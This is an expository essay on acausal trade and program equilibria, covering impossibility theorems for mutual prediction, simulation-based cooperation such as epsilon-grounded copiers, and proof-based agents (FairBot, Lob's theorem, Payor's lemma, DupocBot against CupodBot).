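Nachbar studied two players who repeat a game forever. Each begins with a belief about the other's strategy, updates it by the rules of probability, and plays a best response. No belief lets a player learn to predict every opposing strategy. For any forecasting rule, a repeated-game version of Contrary plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of at most one half, and Right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least one half in every round.

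The players could instead concentrate on a limited set of strategies, which Nachbar calls conventional. Ideally, each player would learn to predict the other whenever both follow conventional strategies, and each would have a conventional strategy that is a best response to its belief. A set containing only one Nash equilibrium satisfies both conditions, but then the players have in effect agreed on what to do before they start. To exclude this, Nachbar requires the set to be *neutral*. Among other things, it must not depend on the payoffs, it must treat both players and all actions alike, and if it contains a strategy, it must also contain trivial variants, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.

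Nachbar proved that in a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy both conditions for a neutral set if the players care little enough about future rounds. These are the games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies and several other well-known games, no beliefs satisfy both conditions however patient the players are.

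In matching pennies, for example, suppose a player uses a conventional strategy that does not randomize. Because the set of conventional strategies is neutral, it also gives the opponent a strategy that beats the player's in every round. A player able to learn that it faced such an opponent would stop following its original strategy, so that strategy cannot be optimal.

For example, let the conventional strategies be "always heads", "always tails" and "toss a coin". The player who wants to match can soon tell whether its opponent is playing "always heads", and should then show heads too, but none of the three strategies adapts in this way. Adding adaptive strategies to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best response then has to be even more complicated.

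The same thing can happen between players who want to cooperate. Nachbar changes the payoffs so that both players win when the coins match, and keeps the same three strategies. Suppose one player starts with heads and the other with tails, and each then switches to what the other showed first. Their coins fail to match again, and Nachbar cannot rule out that this continues. Nachbar remarks that real players would probably find some way to communicate, which the model does not allow. This part of the result matters most for acausal trade, because neither player gains from being mispredicted.

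Nachbar's theorem does not cover the giving game, where refusing is dominant in a single round. Repeating the game creates a different obstacle. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) explain in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* that researchers have known since the 1990s that a program can play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma using a strategy that has best responses, but no program can carry out any of them. Nachbar and Zame studied the same question in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* for players who value later rounds less.

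Dargaj and Simonsen worked out which repeated games have this feature when players care only about their long-run average payoff. A game has it if some player can earn more than its *minmax*, the payoff it can still get when the opponent picks the action that hurts it most. In the giving game, where players can cooperate, the minmax is 0 and the highest payoff is 3, so the repeated game has the feature. Repeated rock-paper-scissors, which is purely competitive, does not. The strategies in the proofs use questions that no program can answer correctly in every case, such as whether a given program, if it stops, will output zero. They punish a player whose moves deviate from the right answers. But these strategies need many rounds to test and punish the other player, and an acausal trader makes only one choice.

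### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved an impossibility result for players who don't know exactly what each other wants. The result holds whatever the players believe and however they learn.

In one example, A and B play matching pennies every day for small treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on which of them showed heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

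Suppose B has been alternating between heads and tails, and A expects tails next. A then shows tails for certain. If B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. No pair of definite choices lets both players predict correctly, so at least one of them must randomize. But a rational player randomizes only if both options are worth exactly the same to it. Say B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. Write u(x, y) for what the result is worth to B when A shows x and B shows y. Then B will randomize only if

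0.127·u(H, H) + 0.873·u(T, H) = 0.127·u(H, T) + 0.873·u(T, T).

B's tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range. After any given number of days, only finitely many histories are possible, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts. The probability that B's tastes make B exactly indifferent between actions under one of these forecasts is zero, so B will almost certainly not randomize. The same reasoning applies to A.

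This argument assumes players who care only about the current day, but the full theorem also covers players who look ahead and might accept a loss today to influence what happens later. It starts with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. Before play begins, each payoff shifts once by a small random amount. For almost all of the resulting payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. "Learning to predict" means that the average squared error of a player's forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. The proof shows that if both players did learn, each would at some point have to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact indifference that has probability zero.

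Foster and Young extend a weaker version to every finite game. If normally distributed amounts change the payoffs, there is some chance that a player never learns to predict the others. This includes the giving game, but it tells us little about trade, because normally distributed changes have no upper or lower limit and can occasionally be large enough to turn any game into something like matching pennies.

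These theorems don't make mutual learning impossible in general. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed a class of strategies that avoids both Nachbar's conditions and Foster and Young's. Even where Foster and Young's theorem applies, an onlooker may be able to predict the players' average behaviour. But a trader who knew only that average would have no evidence that its own choice made any difference to its counterpart's.

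### Opponents and partners

Whether an agent is predictable depends partly on how it reacts to predictions about itself. Suppose an agent in the giving game knows what its counterpart predicts it will do. There are four ways it could react:

| Agent | When the prediction is "gives" | When the prediction is "refuses" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional giver | gives | gives | "gives" |
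| Unconditional refuser | refuses | refuses | "refuses" |
| Copying trader | gives | refuses | both |
| Contrary | refuses | gives | neither |

Either prediction about a copying trader comes true, because its counterpart acts on the prediction and the trader then makes the same choice. Only Contrary makes every prediction false, so the diagonal argument does not prove that two willing traders can't predict each other. Their difficulty is that either prediction would come true, so they have to arrive at the same one.

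Nachbar's players who want their coins to match have this difficulty, and so do machines that follow different versions of Canning's rules. In both cases, the players' assumptions have to be compatible before play begins. Players who meet repeatedly may notice that they keep failing to coordinate. Acausal traders never find out whether they failed, so they have to rely entirely on their starting assumptions.

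Even so, a trader gets the most by refusing when its counterpart expects it to give, which is half of Contrary's behaviour. The other half, giving when the counterpart expects a refusal, only lowers the giver's payoff by 1, so an agent that cares about its own payoff has no reason to do it. The realistic threat to a trader is a *deceiver*, which always refuses but tries to look like an agent that will return a gift.

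Unlike Contrary, a deceiver can be correctly predicted to refuse, even if it learns of the prediction. But by Rice's theorem, no method that always gives an answer can recognise deceivers correctly in every case. Some mistakes are therefore unavoidable, though a trader can choose which kind to make. A cautious trader can avoid being exploited by giving only when it has established that its counterpart will give too, but it will then refuse some honest partners whose code it cannot make sense of.

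How cautious an agent should be depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose A faces a group in which a share d always refuse and the rest give exactly when A gives, and A cannot tell them apart. If A gives, it earns 3(1 − d) − 1 = 2 − 3d on average, and if it refuses, it earns nothing. Giving is therefore worthwhile as long as fewer than two thirds of the group are deceivers. But when A gives, each deceiver earns 3 and each honest trader only 2, so any agent that expects to escape detection has a reason to become a deceiver.

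A trader also doesn't need to predict everyone, whereas the results of Turing, Rice and Binmore concern methods that must succeed against every program. A player in a program game can submit a program that refuses any opponent it cannot work out. Refusing is less useful in acausal trade, because A makes a single choice without knowing which agent B is, and the agents A cannot predict still lower the dependence. A can do somewhat better if the agents it understands value something the others do not, since producing it would benefit only the agents that A expects to give in return.

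## Cutting the recursion short

The simplest way to end mutual simulation is to have some simulated copy answer without running another simulation. A program can do this after a fixed number of levels or at a random point, and which method it uses determines whether a counterpart can cheat.

### Stopping at a fixed depth

Suppose each program in the giving game takes a counter, k, as an extra input.

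- Depth-limited copier: if k is 0, give. Otherwise run the other program with its counter at k − 1, and copy its answer.

Suppose A and B are both depth-limited copiers that start at depth 3. A simulates B at depth 2, which simulates A at depth 1, which simulates B at depth 0. The copy at depth 0 gives without running another simulation, so each copy above it gives, and so does A. B reaches the same answer in the same way. Neither program gives to an agent that always refuses, because the first simulation shows that agent refusing.

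The innermost copy's default becomes every program's answer, as it does with a limited computing budget. If the programs refused when k is 0, both would refuse, and the result A gets from running B gives no reason to choose one default over the other.

The counter also lets a program cheat.

- Cheat: if k is 3, refuse. Otherwise do what the depth-limited copier does.

A runs the cheating program with its counter at 2, finds that it gives, and gives too. The real cheating program starts at 3 and refuses, so its payoff is 3 and A's is −1. A could detect the cheating only by running the program with the counter at 3, but if both programs always passed on the full count, the counter would never reach 0.

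Hiding the counter does not help if an agent can work out in some other way that nobody is simulating it. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a device that simulates two agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma and shows both real agents the result before they choose. The simulated agents have no such device. An agent that has watched a simulation therefore knows that it is real and that its choice can no longer affect the other's. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. Adding more levels of simulation does not change this if everyone knows how many there will be.

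### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used a random event in place of a counter. For the giving game, the program is as follows.

- ε-grounded copier: with a small probability ε, give without running the other program. Otherwise run the other program against this one, and copy its answer.

Every run of a program, simulated or real, now receives the same input, the other program's code. A cheating program has no counter to read, so it cannot give when simulated and refuse when run for real.

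If two of these programs meet with ε = 0.05, the outermost run gives immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it starts a second run, which also gives immediately with probability 0.05, and so on. The chain continues beyond n runs with probability 0.95ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain stops with probability 1.

To find the average length of a chain, let E be the expected number of runs, including the outermost. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a chain like the original. So E = 1 + (1 − ε)E, which gives E = 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, 19 of them simulations, and about one chain in a hundred takes more than 90 runs.

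Chance determines how long the chain of runs is, but two ε-grounded copiers always give, regardless of its length. The last run gives, the run above it copies that answer, and so on up to the outermost.

An unconditional refuser receives a gift only when the copier gives without looking. At ε = 0.05, the refuser earns 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 on average, against the 2 it would get from mutual giving, and the copier loses 0.05. A program that gives with probability x earns 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x against an ε-grounded copier. When ε is below 2/3, this rises with x, so always giving is the best reply. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) states the same limit for a game whose payoffs are each 1 higher than those of the giving game. The limit also follows from the condition that dependence must exceed 1/3. The copier gives for certain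 to a program that gives, and with probability ε to one that refuses, so the dependence is 1 − ε, which exceeds 1/3 when ε is below 2/3. The two players may choose different values of ε, and one of them may choose zero.

Two ε-grounded copiers, A and B, can both finish, despite the step-counting argument against mutual simulation, because A runs B's program with fresh random numbers. A has to take longer than its simulated run of B, but not longer than the real B. In one game, A might stop after 3 runs and B after 40. A has only sampled B's behaviour, but one sample is enough here because B gives the same answer whatever its random numbers are.

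The program responds only to what the other program does, so unlike CliqueBot, it doesn't need a partner with identical code. Oesterheld proves that it also achieves mutual cooperation with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, whose cooperative first move corresponds to giving outright. The same method turns other repeated-game strategies that react only to the opponent's last move into programs for a single game. Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators, although in the giving game it could get 3 instead of 2 by refusing to give to them. Filan (2026) called this sad in *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, who replied that an apparent unconditional giver might be part of a test. Its author might have chosen at random between an unconditional giver and a program that gives only to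 those who give to unconditional givers, in which case a program that exploits the first would get nothing from the second.

### Choosing ε

Filan also objected that so much copying back and forth is wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a program could first examine both programs' code, notice that each run copies the one below, and give without running anything. That would replace part of the simulation with reasoning about the code.

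An agent that cannot take this shortcut can save computation by choosing a larger ε. In the earlier example, a limit of 10³⁰ operations allowed twelve levels of simulation. At ε = 0.05, slightly more than half of all chains would need more than twelve levels, while at ε = 0.3, about 1% would. However, the larger ε raises an unconditional refuser's earnings from 0.15 to 0.9 and the copier's loss to it from 0.05 to 0.3. Refusing still earns less than mutual giving, so a partner that wants the trade still has a reason to give.

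The choice of default matters as much as it did for fixed depth. Suppose each program stops the chain with probability 0.05, and A gives when it stops while B refuses. Each then gives about half the time, depending on which program stops the chain, and the two outcomes are independent because A and B run separate chains. Both earn about 1 on average, half of what they could have earned.

### Three or more players

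A random stop barely slows the doubling of copies when each program has two counterparts to simulate. At ε = 0.05, each run still starts 1.9 new runs on average. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% in this case. A value above 1/2 would stop the growth, but the programs would then ignore each other most of the time.

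A program sometimes needs to simulate only one of the other players. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2. Each program can cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulate one of the other two at random and copy its action. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3, because a player who defects in response to a defection lowers both other players' payoffs, including the original defector's.

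This approach fails when the players have to punish one player in particular. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 can each either add 3 to everyone's payoff or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by transferring 3 of its points to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

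Their solution is to treat random numbers as part of a program's input. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.41, 0.77, 0.02. The count is two, and the program proceeds as follows:

1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list without its first two entries. They find 0.02 immediately and act without simulating anyone.
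2. It runs them all again on the list without its first entry. They have a count of one, so they simulate the first round and respond to it.
3. It looks at both rounds and chooses its own action.

All the simulations stop at the same entry, so they go at most two levels deep however many players there are. No program can detect whether another has removed entries from its list, so none can detect whether it is in a simulation. Many of the runs are duplicates. If each program repeats them all, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the process stops with probability 1. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected time finite.

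If every player receives the same list, all the programs simulate the same history, as if they had played a repeated game together. For this case Cooper and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the giving game that minimum is 0, so mutual giving qualifies. It also qualifies if A always gives and B gives 40% of the time, which is worth 0.2 to A and 2.6 to B. The theorem doesn't determine which of these arrangements the players will choose.

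Without a shared list, each player can use a single list of its own for all its simulations, and the programs still finish. But the players then simulate different histories, so they may disagree about whether anyone needs punishing.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and any other pirate gets 0. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two pirates do, the lawyers enforce a fair split that leaves everyone with 9. With a shared list, full cooperation is an equilibrium because any two pirates can limit the third to 9 by hiring lawyers.

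Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can use its own random numbers to defect with probability 3/4. The other two each detect this in at most 3/4 of cases, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. So they both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still earns about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that work purely by simulation can make full cooperation an equilibrium here.

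Without shared randomness, two players can also face limits on which outcomes they can make equilibria. In another of their games, player 1 has $3 and may keep it or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and may either return $4 or keep everything. The list-based programs can't make sending and returning an equilibrium. It becomes one if player 2's program returns the $4 and player 1 simulates that program twice, sending the money only if both runs return the $4. One simulation isn't enough, because player 2 could then keep everything a quarter of the time and earn $2.25 on average instead of $2.

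The most useful of these results for acausal trade may be Cooper and colleagues' folk theorem for games with *additively separable* payoffs, where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by an amount that doesn't depend on what the others do. The theorem needs no shared randomness. It covers the giving game, because a gift always lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. It also covers trade among many agents, as long as the values of their gifts add up. It does not cover gifts that lose value as more arrive, or a project that fails unless several agents contribute.

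### Simulating the game together

Kovarik and colleagues also study a version of their device in which the simulated agents have the device too. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device won't start another simulation, and the agents there must choose immediately. The pair above then chooses, followed by the next pair, and so on up to the real agents, with each pair seeing everything that happened below it. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

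An agent in this position knows how many levels are below it but not how many are above. Suppose both agents in the giving game follow the rule "give unless someone below has refused". If an agent refuses, it has a 1% chance of being real and getting 3. Otherwise every pair above it refuses, including the real one, and the payoff is 0. Refusing therefore earns 0.03 on average, and giving earns 2. Giving is at least as good as refusing if the probability of another level above is at least 1/3.

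Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, in which the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. This gives a folk theorem for any number of players. As in repeated games, mutual refusal and unfair arrangements are still equilibria. For example, one agent could insist on receiving a gift without giving one back whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten.

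Cooperation fails if the agents know the maximum depth. Suppose the device continues with probability 0.8 after each of the first three levels and never runs a fourth simulation. An agent that has seen three simulations knows that it is real, so it refuses. An agent that has seen two infers that any pair above it will refuse regardless of what it does, so it refuses as well, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest. Real agents have limited computing power, so the method requires them to be uncertain where the limit lies.

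The agents have an ordinary causal reason to give. An agent that may be in a simulation can affect what the real agents do, so even a causal decision theorist should give if it cares about the real outcome. Neal's exception for predictors who simulate a person's thoughts relies on the same reasoning, which also applies to an agent that might be one of the runs inside an ε-grounded copier. Simulation could therefore lead causal decision theorists to make trades they would otherwise refuse.

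It can do so only if the agent cannot distinguish simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues think this is easy to arrange for simple programs. In their example, Alice and Bob each authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each submits a program whose only input is the results of earlier simulations and whose only output is the amount to donate. If the agents instead had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

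### What traders without contact lack

All these methods assume that an agent knows its counterpart's exact program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* calls this a strong assumption even for today's AI systems, where an agent may know only that another comes from the same company or family of models. An acausal trader would usually know even less about its counterpart.

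An approximate copy is a poor substitute for an exact one, because errors accumulate along the chain of simulations. Suppose two ε-grounded copiers meet, with ε = 0.05, and each simulation is independently wrong 5% of the time. Each agent then gives with a probability of only about 0.67. Raising ε to 0.3 shortens the chains and raises this probability to about 0.91.

A trader that somehow had the other's code would still need the means to run it. If B studies its surroundings before deciding, A has to simulate those surroundings in enough detail that the simulated B behaves like the real one, even though A has never observed them. At ε = 0.05, A has to work through an average of 20 complete decisions to make one. And if B's program never finishes on its own, A's simulation won't either.

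The versions for several players may also need a common source of randomness, which traders who cannot observe any of the same events would lack. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could run a joint simulation, or that the players could use cryptography to run it together, but both require contact. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε would still finish, but would no longer correspond exactly to repeated games.

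The digits of π would not work as a substitute, even though they are available everywhere. If traders agreed on where in the digits to begin, an agent could check whether its own list began there. It would then know whether it was the outermost run, and could cheat just as it could with a fixed counter.

The two-player ε-grounded copier avoids this problem because it needs only private random numbers. But the traders most likely to have each other's code are exact copies, whose choices match without simulation.

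## Proving instead of simulating

A short proof can establish what a program will do even when nobody could finish running it. For example, a program that counts down from 10¹⁰⁰ to zero and then gives would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps to run, but a few lines prove that it gives. The count falls by one at each step, so it reaches zero, and the next instruction is to give.

The two programs that run each other never stop, and no correct proof could show otherwise. The traders need different programs, which look for proofs about each other instead of running each other.

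### FairBot

The FairBots mentioned earlier are the best-known programs of this kind. In the giving game, each one works as follows.

- FairBot: search for a proof that the other program gives to me. If I find one, give.

The proofs are written in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer can check each line. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are finite texts, so a number can encode each of them, and statements about programs can be written as statements about numbers.

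A FairBot gives to another program only after finding a proof that the other program gives to it. If its proof system proves only true statements, a FairBot therefore never gives to a program that refuses it.

Two FairBots, A and B, both give when they meet, though this is less obvious. A proof that A gives seems to require a proof that B finds a proof that A finds a proof, and so on, which looks as endless as nested simulation. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty a version of this question. Around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and the programs would refuse.

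### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ X for "the system proves X", and □X for the sentence, in the system's own language, "there is a proof of X". Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □X → X, then ⊢ X.

In words, if the system can prove that X would be true if X were provable, then it can prove X.

The premise is stronger than it looks. Anyone who trusts the system believes that whatever it proves is true, but a consistent system cannot prove this about itself in general. If X is "0 = 1", for example, proving □X → X amounts to proving that the system contains no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

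With two FairBots, the premise follows from their code, so we don't need to assume that everything the proof system proves is true. Let G be the statement "A and B both give".

1. Suppose there is a proof of G. With a few more lines it becomes a proof that B gives, and another that A gives.
2. A searches through all proofs, so it would find the first of these and give. B would find the second and give. G would then be true.
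3. Steps 1 and 2 use only facts about the two programs, so the system can carry them out itself. Therefore ⊢ □G → G.
4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ G.
5. A proof of G therefore exists, so each program finds the proof it needs, and both give.

The proof of Löb's theorem depends on a sentence that refers to its own provability, much as a program can contain its own text. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then A and B both give". The proof uses three rules: if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable; if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion; and the system proves □X → □□X for any X.

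1. ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → G), by the construction of Ψ.
2. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □G), from line 1 by the first two rules.
3. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, by the third rule.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □G, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □G → G, the premise.
6. ⊢ □Ψ → G, from lines 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ Ψ, from lines 1 and 6.
8. ⊢ □Ψ, from line 7 by the first rule.
9. ⊢ G, from lines 6 and 8.

Because Ψ refers to itself, these nine lines don't need to include an endless chain of A's proof about B's proof about A's proof.

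FairBots also don't need the arbitrary default that decides whether depth-limited copiers give. Two FairBots give to each other even though neither starts with a proof, because each looks only for a proof that the other gives, and the existence of such a proof makes both give.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a lemma that leads to the same kind of cooperation with less machinery. In the version given by *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates", or in the giving game, "everyone gives". The lemma is:

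If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The inner part, □x → x, means that if the group can prove that it will give, it gives. The post calls such a group trustworthy. The premise is therefore that if the group can prove that it is trustworthy, it gives. The proof has six lines.

| | Formula | Why it holds | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x → (□x → x) | a true statement follows from anything | If the group gives, it is trustworthy. |
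| 2 | ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | line 1 and the first two rules | If the group provably gives, it is provably trustworthy. |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | the premise | If the group is provably trustworthy, it gives. |
| 4 | ⊢ □x → x | lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□x → x) | line 4 and the first rule | The group is provably trustworthy. |
| 6 | ⊢ x | lines 3 and 5 | The group gives. |

Agents satisfy the premise if each gives whenever it finds a proof of □x → x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) proves the result for three agents, each of which may use its own formal system. By the paper's count, the whole argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The lemma needs neither the self-referring sentence Ψ nor the third rule.

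When □ means "provable", the new test accepts the same groups as a search for a proof of x, because Löb's theorem turns any proof of □x → x into a proof of x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) makes this point and adds that the two approaches may accept different groups if □ means something weaker, such as "believed with high probability".

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described never reaches a decision against an agent that always refuses to cooperate, because it keeps searching for a proof that doesn't exist. A usable version has to stop searching at some point. Critch and colleagues call theirs DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

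- DupocBot(k): search all proofs of up to k symbols for one that the other program gives to me. If I find one, give. Otherwise refuse.

If k is too small, the search is useless. Critch and colleagues note that ten characters are too few to prove even that an unconditional refuser refuses. They note that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

Löb's theorem on its own does not show that two DupocBots give, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, closed this gap. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of DupocBot(k) both give", and write □ₙX for "X has a proof of at most n symbols". Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some k₁,

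□_f(k) p[k] → p[k],

where f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then there is some k₂ for which the system proves p[k] for every k above k₂. For two DupocBots, f(k) is simply k: if a proof of at most k symbols exists, both programs find it and give.

The logarithm comes from writing out k. A single proof of fixed length covers every k above k₂, but applying it to a particular k requires writing out that number, whose digit count grows only with log k. Suppose, for example, that the general proof has 1,000,000 symbols and each binary digit of k adds 20. At k = 1,100,000, which has 21 binary digits, the proof has 1,000,420 symbols and fits within the limit of k symbols. At k = 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, the proof has 1,000,400 symbols and is too long.

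Nobody has worked out the real threshold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists it as an open problem and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate in a weak formal system. The threshold depends partly on the length of the proof the system needs to verify another proof. Critch assumed that this length grows in proportion to the length of the proof being verified. The best result for a fully specified system is a polynomial of degree 16, which comes from the Lean formalization described below. That is good enough for the theorem, because any power of log k eventually falls below k, but k may have to be very large before it does. If the proof needed (log₂ k)¹⁶ symbols, k would have to exceed about 3 × 10³². The true requirement may be far smaller, since 16 is only an upper bound.

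Finding the proof takes additional computation. Critch and colleagues define their programs to try every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, an agent that could check 10³⁰ strings would get no further than strings of 15 symbols. They point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues leave open whether a version with a practical search method would run on an ordinary computer, and how far the two programs could differ.

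Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot does not need a partner with the same code or even the same programming language. It gives to any program that reliably gives to those whose cooperation is easy to verify. For a program that DupocBot can prove will give, the dependence is 1, slightly better than the 1 − ε of an ε-grounded copier. But it refuses cooperative programs whose code is too complicated to analyse in k symbols.

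### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues also studied DupocBot's mirror image, which they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection".

- CupodBot(k): search all proofs of up to k symbols for one that the other program refuses me. If I find one, refuse. Otherwise give.

When k is large, two CupodBots both refuse, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. It gives unless it finds a proof that the other program will refuse, and it never refuses a program that gives to it. The argument is the same as for two DupocBots, with the actions swapped. A proof that they refuse would make them refuse, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

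Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot refuses and CupodBot gives, but they could not prove it. Each program is the other with "give" and "refuse" swapped, so one would expect them to choose opposite actions. This was difficult to prove because swapping the words in the programs does not swap them in the formal system the programs use.

In November 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Colomban Duclaux and colleagues, settled the question for a system built to have this symmetry. They added two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which is which. They measured the length of a proof by the number of symbols in it.

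1. Exchange the two action symbols throughout any proof. No axiom treats them differently, so the result is also a valid proof, and it has the same length.
2. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot gives. With the actions and programs exchanged, this becomes a proof that DupocBot refuses, which is what CupodBot searches for. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would give and CupodBot would refuse. But DupocBot never gives to a program that refuses it.
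4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot refuses and CupodBot gives.

This holds for every k. In the giving game, DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot loses 1. When k is large, the outcomes among four simple programs are as follows.

| | Always gives | Always refuses | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | both give | both refuse | both give | only CupodBot gives |
| CupodBot | both give | both refuse | only CupodBot gives | both refuse |

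Duclaux and colleagues also formalized their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. To trust the theorems, a reader needs to check only ten definitions, because Lean's core program verifies the rest.

The work also found a problem with reasoning about "if I give". In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Critch and colleagues had defined DIMCID, a program that refuses if it can prove "if I give, the other refuses" and otherwise gives. They expected it to give to an unconditional giver, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it refuses everyone. A proof that DIMCID refuses would also prove "if I give, the other refuses", because "I give" would be false. DIMCID would then refuse, so the prediction that it refuses is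 self-fulfilling, whatever the other program does. A trader therefore cannot use a provable conditional of this sort to determine whether B's choice depends on its own.

### Proving that a search failed

Self-fulfilling predictions have surprisingly short proofs. It can be much harder to prove that another program's search will find nothing, and programs that refuse by default often refuse because their search found nothing.

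Duclaux and colleagues show the difficulty with AntiBot, an agent similar to Contrary. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it refuses. It gives if it finds one and refuses if it does not. If it found such a proof, it would give, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So no such proof exists, and AntiBot refuses, but this fact can't be proved in k symbols or fewer. A proof that a search failed therefore can't always fit within the length limit of the search itself.

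This matters for traders who want to withhold gifts from unconditional givers. PrudentBot gives only if it can prove that the other program gives to it and that the other program refuses an unconditional refuser. It therefore refuses an unconditional giver and earns 3, where DupocBot would earn 2. But DupocBot refuses an unconditional refuser only because its proof search fails, so PrudentBot must prove that the search fails before it can give to DupocBot.

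Whether such a proof fits within the limit depends on how many symbols the system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that this number is at least some fixed power of n, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. If the required proofs fit, PrudentBot and DupocBot both give, and so do two PrudentBots. If they don't fit, both agents refuse in each pairing. Trying to earn an extra point from unconditional givers therefore makes trade with honest partners uncertain.

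Agents that use Payor's test face the opposite danger when their searches have limits, because they may give to an agent that always refuses. Suppose such an agent looks for a proof of "if x has a proof of at most j symbols, then x is true", and its counterpart always refuses. Since x is then false, the statement just means that x has no proof of at most j symbols. This is true, and the system can prove it by checking every string of up to j symbols. If the agent's own limit is high enough to allow a proof that long, it will find one and give. DupocBot avoids this because it tries to prove outright that the other program gives.

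### Critch's case for proof, and a reviewer's doubts

In *acausal normalcy*, Critch bases the claim that arguments are cheaper than nested simulations on these theorems. The post names Löb's theorem as one way for an argument to validate itself, and recommends Payor's lemma as simpler. It applies the same idea to norms: reflecting on whether others who reflect on a norm would support it looks circular, but Critch claims that it ends as the six-line proof does. (Critch's larger interest is in agreements among many civilizations at once, more than in trades between pairs.)

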